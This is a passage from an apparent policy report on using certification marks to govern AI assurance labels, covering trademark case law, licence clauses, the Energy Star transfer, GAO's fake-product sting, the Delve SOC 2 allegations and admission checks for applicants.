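The fourth ground is discriminatory refusal to certify. If a standard is open to any customer-service system, the owner cannot turn one away because its vendor is a rival, a critic or a reseller. SWI also made this argument, claiming that the Federation's standard demanded too much work in Switzerland. The Board declined to judge the standard's content and asked only whether the Federation applied it uniformly. Nothing in the record showed that SWI had formally applied or that its watches qualified. The Federation could rely on its business records, which is a good reason for an AI scheme to keep a dated file on every application, including rejected ones.

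An owner may still exclude whole categories of product, but it has to do so in the standard. Rubin contrasts Alaska and Colorado, which both legalised marijuana. Alaska's existing standard for its "Alaska Grown" mark covered plants grown in the state, but Alaska refused to put the mark on marijuana, to protect its federal funding. Colorado wrote an exclusion for marijuana into its certification marks from the start. An AI scheme that does not want its badge on companion chatbots for children should write that exclusion into its standard before anyone applies.

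### How much control is enough

The main test for control comes from the Federal Circuit's decision in *Midwest Plastic Fabricators, Inc. v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc.* (1990). Midwest made PVC elbows for the pipes that enclose electrical wiring, and sold them under UL's safety mark while petitioning to cancel the mark's registrations. The court rejected both of Midwest's challenges.

Midwest first argued that UL was not using its marks to certify anything. UL's president had testified that a mark on a product was a declaration by the manufacturer, not UL, that the product met UL's standards. The court distinguished who applies a mark from what the mark is for. UL's registrations allowed authorised companies to apply the marks to certify that representative samples met its standards, and Midwest had no evidence that UL allowed any other use.

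An AI scheme can copy this arrangement with a licence under which each use of the badge counts as the developer's own declaration that the system on sale matches the evaluated one. A developer that changes the model and keeps the badge has then made a false statement. The scheme should tell buyers that the badge is the developer's declaration, since many will assume that the evaluator checks every version.

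Midwest also argued that UL had lost control of its mark. Its expert, a university professor, had found that some elbows with UL marks failed impact tests. Midwest also proved that a competitor, National Pipe Company, had sold conduit with counterfeit UL marks. The statute does not define "control". The judges held that it means reasonable control, "such control as is practicable under all the circumstances of the case", because absolute control would be impracticable, if not impossible. They added that the owner has an affirmative duty to monitor those who use its mark, because the rule is meant to protect the public from being misled.

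The facts favoured UL. Its roughly 500 inspectors worked out of more than 200 centres, and in 1987 they carried out about 438,000 inspections in 38,900 factories, or about 11 per factory. UL issued over 9 billion labels that year, or roughly 20,000 for every inspection. It inspected only a sample of the labelled products, but the law did not require more.

Midwest's impact tests were weaker evidence than they looked because they did not account for the elbows' age or exposure to sunlight, both of which make PVC brittle, and UL's standard for elbows did not require an impact test. The counterfeits were real, but UL responded by having its own staff inspect all of National's conduit, although its registrations required only representative samples. The Board found this sufficient, and the Federal Circuit saw no clear error.

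A small AI scheme should not rely too heavily on this decision. Midwest bore the burden of proof, the appeal judges deferred to the Board's view of the facts, and UL could point to its vast inspection network. "Practicable" may also set a higher standard for AI than it did for pipes. Sending test prompts to an online service costs far less than sending an inspector to a factory, so a court could reasonably expect more frequent checks.

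Critics of a label can learn from the failed impact tests. Evidence that a certified system leaks more personal data than its scheme allows would be much more damaging than evidence that Model M gives customers wrong answers. Model M's scheme never tested accuracy, so wrong answers do not show that the scheme lacks control.

Owners also need proof of what they did about misuse. In the Swiss case, SWI found a number of unauthorised uses of the marks, but the Federation could show that it had hired worldwide watching services, opposed trademark applications, obtained sample watches and acted against false labels. Heavner thinks SWI might have won without that record. An AI scheme should log each report of misuse, how the scheme responded and how long the response took.

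### When others may name the mark

Owning a mark does not let a scheme control every mention of its name. A journalist has to name a badge to criticise it, and a vendor may have to name one to describe its product truthfully. Lawyers call this nominative use, the use of another organisation's mark to refer to that organisation's own product or service.

A dispute between ISC2 and Security University shows where truthful use of a certification mark can go wrong. ISC2, a non-profit, awards the CISSP certification to information-security professionals who pass its exam and meet its other requirements. Security University sells classes that prepare people for the exam. Both sides agreed that the school could say so, and that its certified instructors could call themselves certified. But between 2010 and 2012 the school's advertisements called one certified instructor, Clement Dupuis, a "Master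 CISSP" or "CISSP Master". ISC2 objected that no such grade existed. The school's founder, Sondra Schneider, replied by email that Dupuis was a master "according to the dictionary" because he was a male teacher.

In *International Information Systems Security Certification Consortium, Inc. v. Security University, LLC* (2016), the trial judge ruled for Security University, the school. He thought that only confusion about who was offering the classes counted, and he doubted that someone who had earned the certification could infringe the mark. The Second Circuit ruled that confusion about sponsorship, affiliation or approval also counts, and that a properly certified user can still infringe. It cited the trademark board's refusal to register "Darjeeling Nouveau" for tea made entirely of certified Darjeeling, because buyers could still be confused.

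The appeal judges told trial courts to ask three questions in such cases, in addition to the circuit's usual eight-factor test for confusion:

1. Is the mark necessary to identify the product or service?
2. Does the seller use only as much of the mark as it needs? Size, emphasis and repetition all matter here.
3. Does the seller do anything else to suggest endorsement, or does its wording reflect the true relationship?

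The appeal judges then sent the case back without deciding whether the school had infringed. Only some of the school's advertisements had carried a line at the bottom stating that ISC2 did not endorse the classes. The trial judge had counted this in the school's favour, but the appeal judges did not say how much weight it deserved.

Applied to the recruitment vendor, the three questions suggest the following answers, assuming that the assistant really runs on Model M 2.1.

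| Vendor's claim | Likely view |
|---|---|
| "Runs on Model M 2.1", in plain text | Acceptable, because it identifies a component and mentions no certification |
| "Example Scheme tested Model M 2.1 for customer service. It has not tested this product." | Probably acceptable, because it names the scheme once and states the relationship accurately |
| The scheme's badge beside the assistant's name | Risky, because a badge is more than the vendor needs and suggests approval |
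| "Example Scheme Certified Recruiter" | Very risky, because it invents a certification, much as "Master CISSP" did |

The second claim differs from the short wording the scheme permits. The vendor never signed the licence, so the scheme cannot hold the vendor to that wording and can object only if the claim is likely to confuse buyers. The same applies to an evaluator's name, which may be an ordinary trademark.

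Outcomes also depend on the court. The Ninth Circuit uses its own version of the three questions in place of its usual test for confusion, while the Third Circuit treats fair use as a defence that can succeed even when some confusion is likely. Goldman argues in *Second Circuit Muddies The Trademark Nominative Use Doctrine* that people who mention trademarks in socially useful ways need certainty and cheap resolutions, and that the Second Circuit moved further away from both. His concern is reasonable because an eleven-factor test is expensive to argue about, and a small reseller or reviewer may delete a truthful sentence rather than defend it. A scheme owner can reduce that cost by publishing examples of wording it promises not to challenge.

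### How much freedom certifiers should have

Fromer argues that US law gives certifiers too much freedom. It lets them set standards so vague that they can exclude anyone they like, and it lets them redefine clear standards without oversight. In one of her examples, a kosher restaurant in New York could not get a certificate until it changed its name. In another, an independent film was refused an R rating, and its producer complained that far gorier non-independent films had received one. An AI scheme could do similar harm if it left "agent" undefined and interpreted the word generously for large customers, or if it added an expensive requirement just as a small competitor was about to pass.

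Vague marks also mislead buyers. Fromer imagines a "Goodlite" mark that buyers take to mean "under five pounds" when it means "lighter than similar goods". A badge for "resistance to prompt injection" could likewise mean that fewer than 2% of attacks succeeded, or only that the system did better than its rivals.

Her remedies are mostly procedural. Certifiers would publish their standards and give reasons for their decisions, affected businesses could comment on proposed changes, and someone would audit a random sample of the decisions. Antitrust law would deal with anticompetitive conduct that these procedures did not prevent. She does not ask for fixed standards, because certifiers can have good, pro-competitive reasons to change them.

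There is a strong case for letting AI certifiers set and revise their own standards. Attackers keep inventing new forms of prompt injection, so a fixed standard would soon be outdated. Trademark examiners are also poorly placed to decide what leak rate is tolerable. Rubin even argues that the law is too strict for state governments that act as certifiers, because they need to update their standards as public policy changes. But he agrees that the remedies against certifiers are weak. The trademark office can cancel the mark of a certifier that refuses a qualifying product, but the cancellation section contains no other penalty. Cancellation is a crude remedy because it would also hurt every company that had earned the label.

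If a scheme published everything, developers could train their systems to pass the test. According to the technology trade body techUK (2024), the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. But Heavner reads the rule against discriminatory refusal as barring secret criteria. A scheme can address both concerns by publishing the properties it tests, the pass marks and the reasons for each decision, while keeping the test prompts secret. It could then follow most of Fromer's procedure with few drawbacks, and the written reasons would be its best defence against a claim of discrimination.

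British and European law puts more of the scrutiny at the start. Under the UK's Trade Marks Act 1994, an applicant must file regulations that cover who may use the mark, what the mark certifies, how the owner tests and supervises, what fees the owner charges and how disputes are settled. The registrar must also be satisfied that the applicant is competent to certify. Fromer notes that the UK government approves the fees so that high prices don't exclude businesses that would otherwise qualify. Owners of an EU certification mark, available since 2017, must file similar regulations, including sanctions for misuse.

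The UK and EU also have stricter conflict-of-interest rules. Both bar a business from owning a certification mark if it supplies goods or services of the kind certified. The US bars the owner only from supplying products that carry the mark. At least on the wording of the US statute, a model developer could therefore own a mark and certify its rivals' models if it left its own unmarked, which the UK and EU would not allow.

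### What the licence should contain

Owners control the use of their marks mainly through written licences. Under UL's agreement, as the Federal Circuit describes it, a manufacturer had to order its marks through UL from an authorised printer, run its own testing programme and admit UL's inspectors. If an inspector found a departure from UL's requirements, the manufacturer could not ship the affected products until it had resolved the problem, though inspectors could let minor variations pass if they did not affect safety. ISC2's rules prohibit combining its logo with other words or images, or using it to imply approval that ISC2 has not given.

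An AI scheme needs similar terms, plus some for resale.

| Clause | What the certificate holder agrees to |
|---|---|
| Scope | Use the badge only for the system and uses in the register entry, and only until the certificate ends |
| Declaration | Accept that each use of the badge is its own statement that the system on sale matches the evaluated system |
| Approved wording | Use the permitted short wording whole, get approval for translations, and never merge the badge with another logo or a product name |
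| No sublicensing | Give no one else permission to use the badge, including hosts, resellers and sister companies |
| Flow-down | Put the badge rules into every resale contract and require resellers to do the same |
| Audit rights | Give the scheme owner configuration records and a list of resellers, and let it test the live service without notice |
| Suspension | Remove the badge within two working days of a suspension notice, with a right of appeal |
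| Correction | Publish a correction wherever the false claim appeared and tell the customers who received it |
| Change of owner | Accept that the licence continues if the mark passes to a new owner |

The bans on sublicensing and the flow-down clause work together. A reseller receives obligations but no permission. For Model M, the developer would put a term like this in its contract with the hosting company:

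> The Host may not use Example Scheme's badge or suggest that Example Scheme has approved the Host's service. The Host must include this clause in its contract with anyone who resells the service. Example Scheme may enforce this clause directly.

The hosting company would then include the same clause in its contract with the recruitment vendor. If the vendor advertised its assistant as certified, the host could cut off its access. The scheme owner is not a party to either contract, and whether an outsider can enforce a contract depends on the law that governs it. If one company in the chain leaves the clause out, the scheme owner has no contractual claim against sellers further down the chain and has to rely on its mark or on false advertising law.

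A developer may be reluctant to discipline a reseller that pays it every month, so the licence can set a deadline. Once the scheme owner reports a misuse, the developer has, say, ten working days to enforce its contract with the reseller or risk losing its own badge. The developer should not lose the badge over a distant seller's lie that it did not know about.

The rules for suspending a licence should also be in writing. An owner that suspends a start-up within a day but gives a large developer three months to fix the same breach could face a claim of discrimination. The correction clause should also let the evaluator speak publicly when a seller misquotes its findings. ORCAA's founder would not comment in the HireVue dispute.

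### Evaluators that issue no label

Many of the best-known AI evaluators don't certify anything, but companies can still quote their results. Some people took METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, for an auditor, and in 2024 it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant number of free tokens (units of model use). If METR owned a certification mark, this free access would not breach the ban on marketing certified goods, but readers of its results should know about the access.

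techUK reports that the UK institute also does not intend its evaluations to act as stamps for a "safe" or "unsafe" system, and that the institute is not a regulator. But Raconteur's *What the UK's AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders* says the institute can provide a "trusted vendor" stamp for models. The same article explains that the institute does not assess how a model affects particular organisations or deployments, which a buyer would want a stamp to cover.

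The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a firmer rule for its traditional calibration and testing services. Under federal regulations (15 CFR 200.113), a result applies only to the particular device at the time of the test, and customers may not use it to imply that NIST endorses them or that the result covers similar devices. This is close to what an AI scheme needs, but the rule was written for measuring instruments. It is unclear how far it binds AI developers that work with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which does not appear to have published its own rule on the use of its name.

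These statements serve the same purpose as one or two licence clauses. They explain what a result does not mean, and NIST's rule also restricts its customers' advertising. None of them requires a developer to pass the restriction on to resellers or correct a false claim. METR, the UK institute and CAISI do not appear to publish such terms, although their private agreements with developers may contain some.

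An evaluator can set terms for the use of its name without owning a certification mark. Its testing agreement can require the developer to give the model version and test date whenever it names the evaluator, to link to the full result, and to leave the evaluator's logo out of sales material. The agreement can also include the flow-down and correction clauses. Resellers that have not signed an agreement could still name the evaluator truthfully, just as they could truthfully refer to a certification mark.

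### When the mark changes hands

A licence's usefulness depends on the organisation that enforces it. Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products and buildings, shows how much must be transferred when the owner changes. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had led the programme since 1992. *ENERGY STAR at the Crossroads* (Reott, 2026), a post for the Alliance to Save Energy, which campaigns for the programme, reports that nearly 90% of households recognise the label.

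Energy Star came under political threat despite being well known. The Trump administration signalled plans to eliminate the programme before Congress provided $33 million to run it, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *DOE’s Energy Star Takeover and Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift*. Bloomberg Government's *EPA’s Popular Energy Star Program Moved to Energy Department* (2026) reports that the EPA's head had also spoken of privatising it or moving it to the Department of Energy (DOE). Meanwhile, the programme lost both leaders and ordinary employees, according to Michigan Public (2026).

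The EPA and DOE's *2026 Memorandum of Agreement on the ENERGY STAR Program* (2026) made DOE the lead agency from 3 March and provides for the transfer of the trademarks, partnership agreements, computer systems and databases. It runs for ten years but is not binding, and either agency can leave with 365 days' notice. The agencies were supposed to agree a detailed plan within 90 days but released it on 28 August, almost three months late. The EPA's *ENERGY STAR* (2026) page gives July 2027 as the date for completing the transfer.

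Moving ENERGY STAR from the EPA to DOE requires transferring more than the trademark. Reott points out that the contracts for running the programme were between private parties and the EPA, and the label has more than 15,000 partners. If DOE took the trademark without the agreements, the EPA would still hold the companies' promises about how to use a label it no longer owned. The trade association ASA's *ENERGY STAR Transition Plan Sets Twelve-Month Path from EPA to DOE* (2026) explains that foreign agreements, including those with Canada, Switzerland and Japan, also have to be transferred.

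Transferring expertise from the EPA to DOE is harder than transferring Energy Star's documents. Utility Dive reports that the transfer plan has separate workstreams for knowledge, legal matters, and data and systems, and that DOE will recruit staff for essential functions. An industry representative told Utility Dive that DOE was well placed to run the programme, but called its ability to match the EPA's outreach an "open question". The transfer may well go smoothly, since Congress has funded Energy Star and the law requires both agencies to preserve the label's integrity.

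AI schemes rarely have that kind of support, and their owners are new organisations. Even the UK's state-backed institute has been renamed the AI Security Institute and is now part of the Cabinet Office. A private owner could run out of money or sell its scheme to a company it certifies. If a model developer bought Model M's scheme and kept the badge on its own models, anyone who believed that the mark damaged them could petition to cancel it. EU law prevents such a sale by allowing an owner to transfer a certification mark only to someone who does not supply the kind of product certified. In the UK, the transfer has no effect without the registrar's consent.

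A scheme owner should choose a successor before it needs one and write its licences so that they can pass to that body. It should also keep a current copy of the register with an independent host and hold enough money in reserve to answer complaints and suspend certificates until the last one expires. For Model M, that means staying in operation until at least 30 June 2027.

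## Checking applicants and auditors before a label is issued

A licence binds only the companies a scheme has admitted. If the scheme admits companies it should have rejected, their badges are genuine and the register lists them. The best-documented test of how easily this can happen involves Energy Star, which had been labelling products for 18 years by 2010.

### The Energy Star sting

Senator Susan Collins asked the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, to find out whether companies could get the Energy Star label for products that did not meet its requirements. In June 2009 GAO investigators began setting up four fictitious manufacturers, each with a website, a rented mailbox and a mobile phone. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes the results.

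The companies first applied to become Energy Star partners, a status manufacturers needed before they could use the logo. Officials accepted all four within two weeks without calling or visiting any of them, and in two cases without looking at the company's website.

Under the programme's rules, partners could not get the label files until they had a qualified product, but GAO's companies received working log-ins before they had one. One version of the label also appeared unprotected on the application forms for washing machines, dishwashers and refrigerators.

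Real buyers found two of the fictitious companies in Energy Star's online list of partners and sent them purchase requests, including some for large recurring orders of a power adapter. The listing alone had made a company with no factory look like a credible supplier. Honest and dishonest manufacturers both had good reason to want a listing, since federal agencies had to buy Energy Star products or others that the government designated as efficient, and nearly $300 million of stimulus money was going into rebates for labelled appliances.

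GAO then submitted 20 fictitious products. On paper, all of them met the efficiency criteria. The early ones resembled products already on the list, and a later one was deliberately absurd. Officials approved 15, rejected two and had not decided on three when the investigation ended. These ten show the range:

| Product | What GAO submitted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Computer monitor | Invented efficiency figures | Approved within 30 minutes |
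| Refrigerator | Invented figures; the form required no outside test | Approved and listed within 24 hours |
| Dehumidifier | Figures 20% better than the best listed model | Approved after GAO confirmed them by e-mail |
| Geothermal heat pump | Figures at least 20% better than similar listed models | Approved with no questions about them |
| Petrol-powered alarm clock | A description of a clock the size of a small generator | Approved with no questions about it |
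| Room air cleaner | No safety file number; a photograph of a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached | Approved in 11 days |
| Ventilating fan | A false claim that the designated laboratory had tested it | Rejected |
| Compact fluorescent bulb | No certification from a designated laboratory | Rejected |
| Decorative light string | Results from an invented "accredited" laboratory | No decision |
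| "Electric office hammer" | A product with no obvious purpose | No decision after more than three months |

The EPA processed the alarm clock's application with an automated tool it had introduced to cut administrative costs. A person reviewed an application only if its numbers triggered a flag. GAO had named the model "Black Gold" and described it as "surprisingly quiet", but its efficiency figures were plausible. EPA officials told GAO that probably nobody had read the description.

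### Which checks worked

Only four of the 20 products needed verification by an outside body. Of these, officials rejected the fan and the bulb, approved the air cleaner and never responded about the light string. Of the other 16 products, they approved 14, left two undecided and rejected none.

Both the fan and the air cleaner were supposed to have outside verification, but officials contacted the outside organization only about the fan. GAO claimed that the Home Ventilating Institute, the laboratory designated for fans, had tested its fan. Officials checked with the institute, learned that it had not, and rejected the application. On the air cleaner's form, GAO left out the requested UL file number, which would show that the product met a safety standard for ozone. Officials asked GAO whether the product met the standard, then accepted an e-mail saying that it did.

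The dehumidifier was approved in much the same way. An official thought its efficiency looked too high and asked the applicant to confirm the figure. An applicant that invents a number will also confirm it, so a query like this catches little besides typing errors.

Three decided cases are too few to show how often outside verification stops fraud. The light string would have been the hardest of the three to catch, because an official who only checked for a laboratory report would have found one.

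The agencies also hoped the law would deter people from lying. Some application forms warned that false statements to the government were a crime, but they cited Title 19 of the US Code instead of Title 18. The partnership agreement had no warning. Officials agreed to correct the citation.

Energy Star's managers conceded that the programme relied mainly on manufacturers' own declarations, but argued that other controls operated after certification: tests of products on sale, twice-yearly checks of labels in shops, and competitors who reported one another. For example, after competitors complained, the DOE took up the testing of some LG refrigerators and later ordered LG to remove the label from some of them.

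GAO acknowledged that it did not test any of those later controls. Its products never went on sale, so no competitor could have bought the alarm clock and exposed it. The 15 approvals therefore show that a dishonest applicant could get the label, but they don't show that three-quarters of real Energy Star products fell short of the standard. The agencies' defence was still weak, because the EPA acknowledged that it tested only high-volume products after sale, and inspectors general at both agencies had found no robust process for testing products on the market. Buyers had also contacted GAO's companies before any later check could have helped them.

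### The 2011 reform

When GAO published its findings in March 2010, the EPA already had a plan, dated December 2009, for independent laboratories to test most kinds of product before certification. Since 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026), products have needed third-party certification and testing in a laboratory that the EPA recognises. Some are also retested once they are on sale.

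This divides work that the manufacturer used to do alone between a laboratory, which measures the product, and a certification body, which decides whether the measurements meet the standard. A company with only a mailbox and a mobile phone would now have to send the laboratory a physical alarm clock, and the laboratory would see that it runs on petrol.

It is harder to say how much the reform helped. The Congressional Research Service's history of the programme lists the 2010 sting but no repeat of it, so there is no later figure to compare with GAO's 15 out of 20. The reform also made the label depend on outsiders doing their work honestly, which a scheme owner cannot take for granted.

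### The Delve allegations

That problem surfaced in the market for SOC 2 reports in 2026. A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's security controls, and business customers often ask for one before buying software, including AI products. A Type II report covers how the controls worked over a period, such as three months. The audited company describes its own systems, but the auditor must design and run the tests and write the conclusions.

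Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that promises to get companies through this process quickly with AI. It said in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. In March, DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous author who claimed to work for a former client, accused the company of fraud in *Delve*. DeepDelver alleged that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that willing audit firms signed them.

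The evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet that linked to draft reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports, searched them for stock sentences, and found one clumsy sentence about scanning devices in 493 of them. The sentence comes from the section in which a company describes itself, and companies often use templates for that, so this figure is not the strongest part of the case, although it has had the most publicity.

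Identical test results are harder to explain. All 259 Type II reports said that the auditor could not test the control for security incidents because "there no security incidents reported", with the same missing verb. All 259 also said that the client had lost no customers and made no significant changes to key roles during the period. If each company independently had a 10% chance of changing a key role in three months, the chance that none of the 259 did so would be 0.9²⁵⁹, or less than two in a trillion.

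Some drafts contained test results and a final opinion before the client had described its systems. Others were apparently trial runs, in which somebody had typed "sdf" as the company's name and the software had produced an audit report for it. DeepDelver says the final reports it compared matched the drafts except for the signature.

Delve denies the allegations. Its chief executive told customers in an e-mail that the claims were false and that their audit reports remained valid. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve says it does not issue reports and that independent auditors, whom customers can choose, are responsible for the final opinions. It also says the evidence it allegedly fabricated consists of standard templates. One audit firm named in the allegations has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy Development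 Corporate.

Templates would explain shared descriptions and policies, but not a finding about customer losses that someone wrote before the auditor had seen any evidence. However, the accuser is anonymous, and the leaked files are drafts. In May, Chio (2026) stressed in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that the allegations remained unproven. His caution is more notable because he runs a company that sells vendor-risk software and so has a commercial interest in doubts about SOC 2. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the matter since.

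DeepDelver's account of being a customer is also useful, partly because it is unflattering. Delve first quoted $15,000 and came down to $6,000 once the client mentioned a competitor. The client had no time to rewrite the security policies, so it adopted them knowing they were inaccurate. It could publish a page listing its security measures before doing any compliance work, and when a customer's questionnaire came back with false answers, "we kept our mouths shut". If this is true, the people best placed to report the problem were benefiting from it, so a scheme owner shouldn't count on certified companies to complain that certification was too easy.

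### Checking the auditors

The response so far has come mainly from the accounting profession. The AICPA, the accountants' institute, says it is looking into the allegations against "a compliance vendor", which it does not name. It can discipline its own members and refer unlicensed firms to state boards of accountancy. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, quietly removed the company from its directory.

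Accounting firms in the AICPA's peer review programme must have their work reviewed every three years. A reviewer who opens a single SOC 2 file may not notice that the report was copied, since a copied report can look professional until it is compared with the original. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), reviewers who suspect a problem will now often compare about five engagements from different partners. If the reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the auditor did not tailor them to the client, the work fails to meet professional standards.

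According to Secureframe, which sells compliance software, an audit firm can hide its peer review results from the AICPA's public search, so buyers may not see them. An AI assurance scheme should refuse auditors that do this.

A scheme owner can also compare reports better than a peer reviewer can, because it receives every report, while the reviewer sees only a sample of five. Software can flag near-identical text on the day a report arrives. The software should ignore standard wording and compare the parts that ought to differ, such as logs, failed attempts and descriptions of what went wrong. Two customer-service systems might each resist 99% of prompt injections, but they are unlikely to fail on exactly the same prompts with the same replies.

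Accreditation adds an outside check on the auditor. An accreditation body examines whether a certification body or laboratory is competent and impartial, observes some of its work and can withdraw its approval. Besides ISO/IEC 42006, the relevant standards are ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products and ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories. Each accreditation covers a specific scope, so a firm accredited to certify information security may not be accredited for AI. The scheme owner should check the scope on the accreditation body's website, because a logo on the auditor's letterhead is weak evidence of accreditation.

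Accreditation bodies see only some of an auditor's work, and they don't remove the auditor's financial reasons to be lenient. For instance, the auditor may depend on a software vendor that sends it hundreds of clients. The AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) warns that such arrangements can pose significant threats to compliance with its code of conduct. An AI scheme can deal with this more directly by choosing the auditor itself from an approved pool, collecting the fee from the applicant and paying the auditor the same amount whatever the result. Applicants will dislike losing the choice. A small scheme may have only two or three qualified auditors to choose from, but it can still ban referral fees and repeat a few of each auditor's tests.

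### Why weak checks attract the worst applicants

Careless admission can make the companies with a label worse, as a group, than those without it. Economists call this adverse selection. A reputable company gains little from a label because customers already trust it, while a dubious company may gain a lot. If applicants only have to pay a fee and fill in a form, dubious companies will apply more often than reputable ones. Real checks give dubious companies less reason to apply because they are likely to fail.

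In a hypothetical market of 1,000 vendors, 100 sell unsafe products. Half of the unsafe vendors (50) apply for a label, but only a fifth of the safe ones (180) do. If the scheme approves every applicant, 22% of labelled products are unsafe, compared with 10% of the whole market, so a buyer would do better to pick a vendor from the whole market at random.

The checks have to be fairly good just to undo this. If every safe applicant passes, the scheme must reject 30 of the 50 unsafe ones to bring the unsafe share of labelled products down to 10%. Here, a check that catches only half of the unsafe applicants would leave the label slightly worse than no information.

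TRUSTe was the best-known company certifying that websites followed sound privacy practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman, an economist then at Harvard Business School, compared sites that held its seal with other popular sites. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically downloaded files from sites and signed up for their e-mails to check for malicious software and spam. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others.

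The gap remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. Without that restriction, it could have arisen because operators of shops and other complex sites have more ways to misbehave than those of a page of text, and are also more likely to want a seal. SiteAdvisor's ratings did not measure exactly what TRUSTe certified, since a site can send a great deal of e-mail while following its published privacy policy, but a buyer who saw the seal would probably not have drawn that distinction. Edelman also found that a stricter privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau did not have the same problem, which suggests that weak checking was the cause, rather than seals in themselves.

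In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that TRUSTe had agreed to pay $200,000 to settle charges over its repeat checks. The FTC alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 the company had skipped annual recertification in more than 1,000 cases while telling the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients go on describing it as a non-profit after it became for-profit in 2008. The payment was less than $200 for each missed check, which may well be less than the checks would have cost.

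Auditors are subject to the same selection. Many of the large companies that asked for DeepDelver's SOC 2 report seem never to have read it. When buyers only want to know that a report exists, a careful auditor charges more for the same result and loses business. DeepDelver says a contact at one certification firm offered to arrange both a SOC 2 report and a second security certificate for less than $2,000. Accountants quoted in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* were worried that software vendors' advertising puts pressure on firms to cut corners. If an AI assurance scheme let applicants shop around for an auditor, the most lenient one would probably grow fastest. The scheme's operators should therefore review an auditor's files when its market share rises suddenly.

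### An admission procedure for an AI label

These cases suggest a procedure in which the applicant never supplies the only evidence for its own claims.

1. **Identity.** The scheme looks up the company in an official business register and contacts it through details found there, not through those on the form. It asks who owns the company, whether another scheme has suspended it and whose model it uses. It gives the applicant no badge files and no public listing.
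2. **Scope.** A person reads the product description and tries the product for a few minutes. This person must be able to say in one sentence what the product does and whether the standard covers it. Software can check the figures, but it should not approve an application on its own.
3. **Suppliers.** The scheme asks the developer and the hosting company which model version, precision and filters the applicant receives. If a supplier will not answer, the application stops.
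4. **Auditor.** The scheme appoints an auditor, checks its accreditation at the source and obtains a signed list of its business ties to the applicant and to any compliance software the applicant uses.
5. **Testing.** The auditor tests the product through an ordinary customer account as well as the one the applicant provides, in case the applicant has prepared a better version for the test. It sends the results and raw logs directly to the scheme.
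6. **Decision.** Someone who took no part in the testing compares the report with earlier ones and writes down the reasons for the decision. An unusually good score leads to a retest, not to an e-mail asking the applicant whether it is correct.
7. **Release.** The badge and the register entry go live together, after the decision.

These checks cost money, which is hardest on small vendors. They also slow approval, and Energy Star's 30-minute approvals were convenient for honest manufacturers too. A scheme can save effort by doing the cheapest steps first, since the first three need no auditor and should remove many of the worst applications. It can also charge smaller companies less. Dropping the outside tests for them would be a mistake, because a fraudulent applicant can easily pose as a small company.

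### Covert test applications

A scheme owner can test its procedure the way GAO did. It hires an outsider to invent a company and apply for the label with a product that should fail. Only the board and one or two senior staff know about the test. The scheme owner should state in its contracts with certification bodies that such tests will happen, so that nobody can complain of being deceived without consent.

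A contractor can make a fake AI product in a day or two by putting a web page and a set of instructions on top of an existing model, so a scheme should expect real fraudsters to do it too. For Model M's scheme, useful fakes would include a customer-service assistant with its personal-data filter switched off, an application with a forged laboratory report, and a recruitment tool described as a customer-service assistant. Another could leave the evidence for one requirement blank to test whether the auditor reports the gap or fills it in. At least one application should be absurd enough that anybody who reads it will notice.

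Some of the secret applications should be ones that deserve to pass. Otherwise a certification body could get a perfect score by rejecting every unfamiliar company, which would be unfair to newcomers and might support a claim of discriminatory refusal.

The scheme should stop each test before the fake product appears on the public register. GAO's fake listings drew orders from real companies, and an AI scheme that published a fake entry would mislead the buyers it is meant to protect. If staff approve a fake, the senior person who knows about the test can hold back the listing and find out which step failed.

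A handful of tests cannot prove much. By the same calculation as for Model M's leak tests, a scheme that rejects all 20 fake applications in a test can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of similar fakes would get through. A small scheme might manage three or four tests a year. These are more useful for revealing particular mistakes, as with the blank UL number, and for letting staff know that the next odd application might be a test.

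### Where the recruitment vendor would be stopped

Suppose the vendor of the recruitment assistant applies for the label and attaches Model M's certificate as evidence. The application fails at the second step because the standard covers customer service and certificate EX-0417 expressly excludes recruitment.

If the vendor falsely calls its product a customer-service assistant, the reviewer who tries it will see that it requests CVs. If the vendor hides this behind a demonstration page, the third step is to ask the hosting company about filter F3, and an honest host will admit that it left the filter out. If the host also lies, the auditor will open an ordinary customer account and find a tool that is connected to job applications and has no delivery look-up.

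A more determined vendor could build a real customer-service assistant, restore the filter and pass honestly. It might then put the badge on its recruitment product, even though its valid certificate covers only the assistant. The admission procedure cannot prevent this, though the register entry would name the product that passed. The procedure also cannot stop a vendor from using the badge without ever applying, as in the original example.

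## Deciding what a rebranded product may claim

Many companies that build on Model M want to tell customers, truthfully, that the underlying system passed a serious test. If the scheme owner only tells them what they may not say, they will make up their own wording. The scheme owner can instead offer them three options: a plain reference to the original result, a derivative certificate or a fresh evaluation. A derivative certificate is a separate certificate for a rebranded product, based partly on the original product's evidence.

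| Option | Cost | Risk of misreading | Suitable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reference: a sentence that names the original certificate and states that it does not cover this product | Almost nothing | High, because buyers may notice the certificate and skip the rest of the sentence | Products that differ a lot from the evaluated system, or whose vendors cannot pay for tests |
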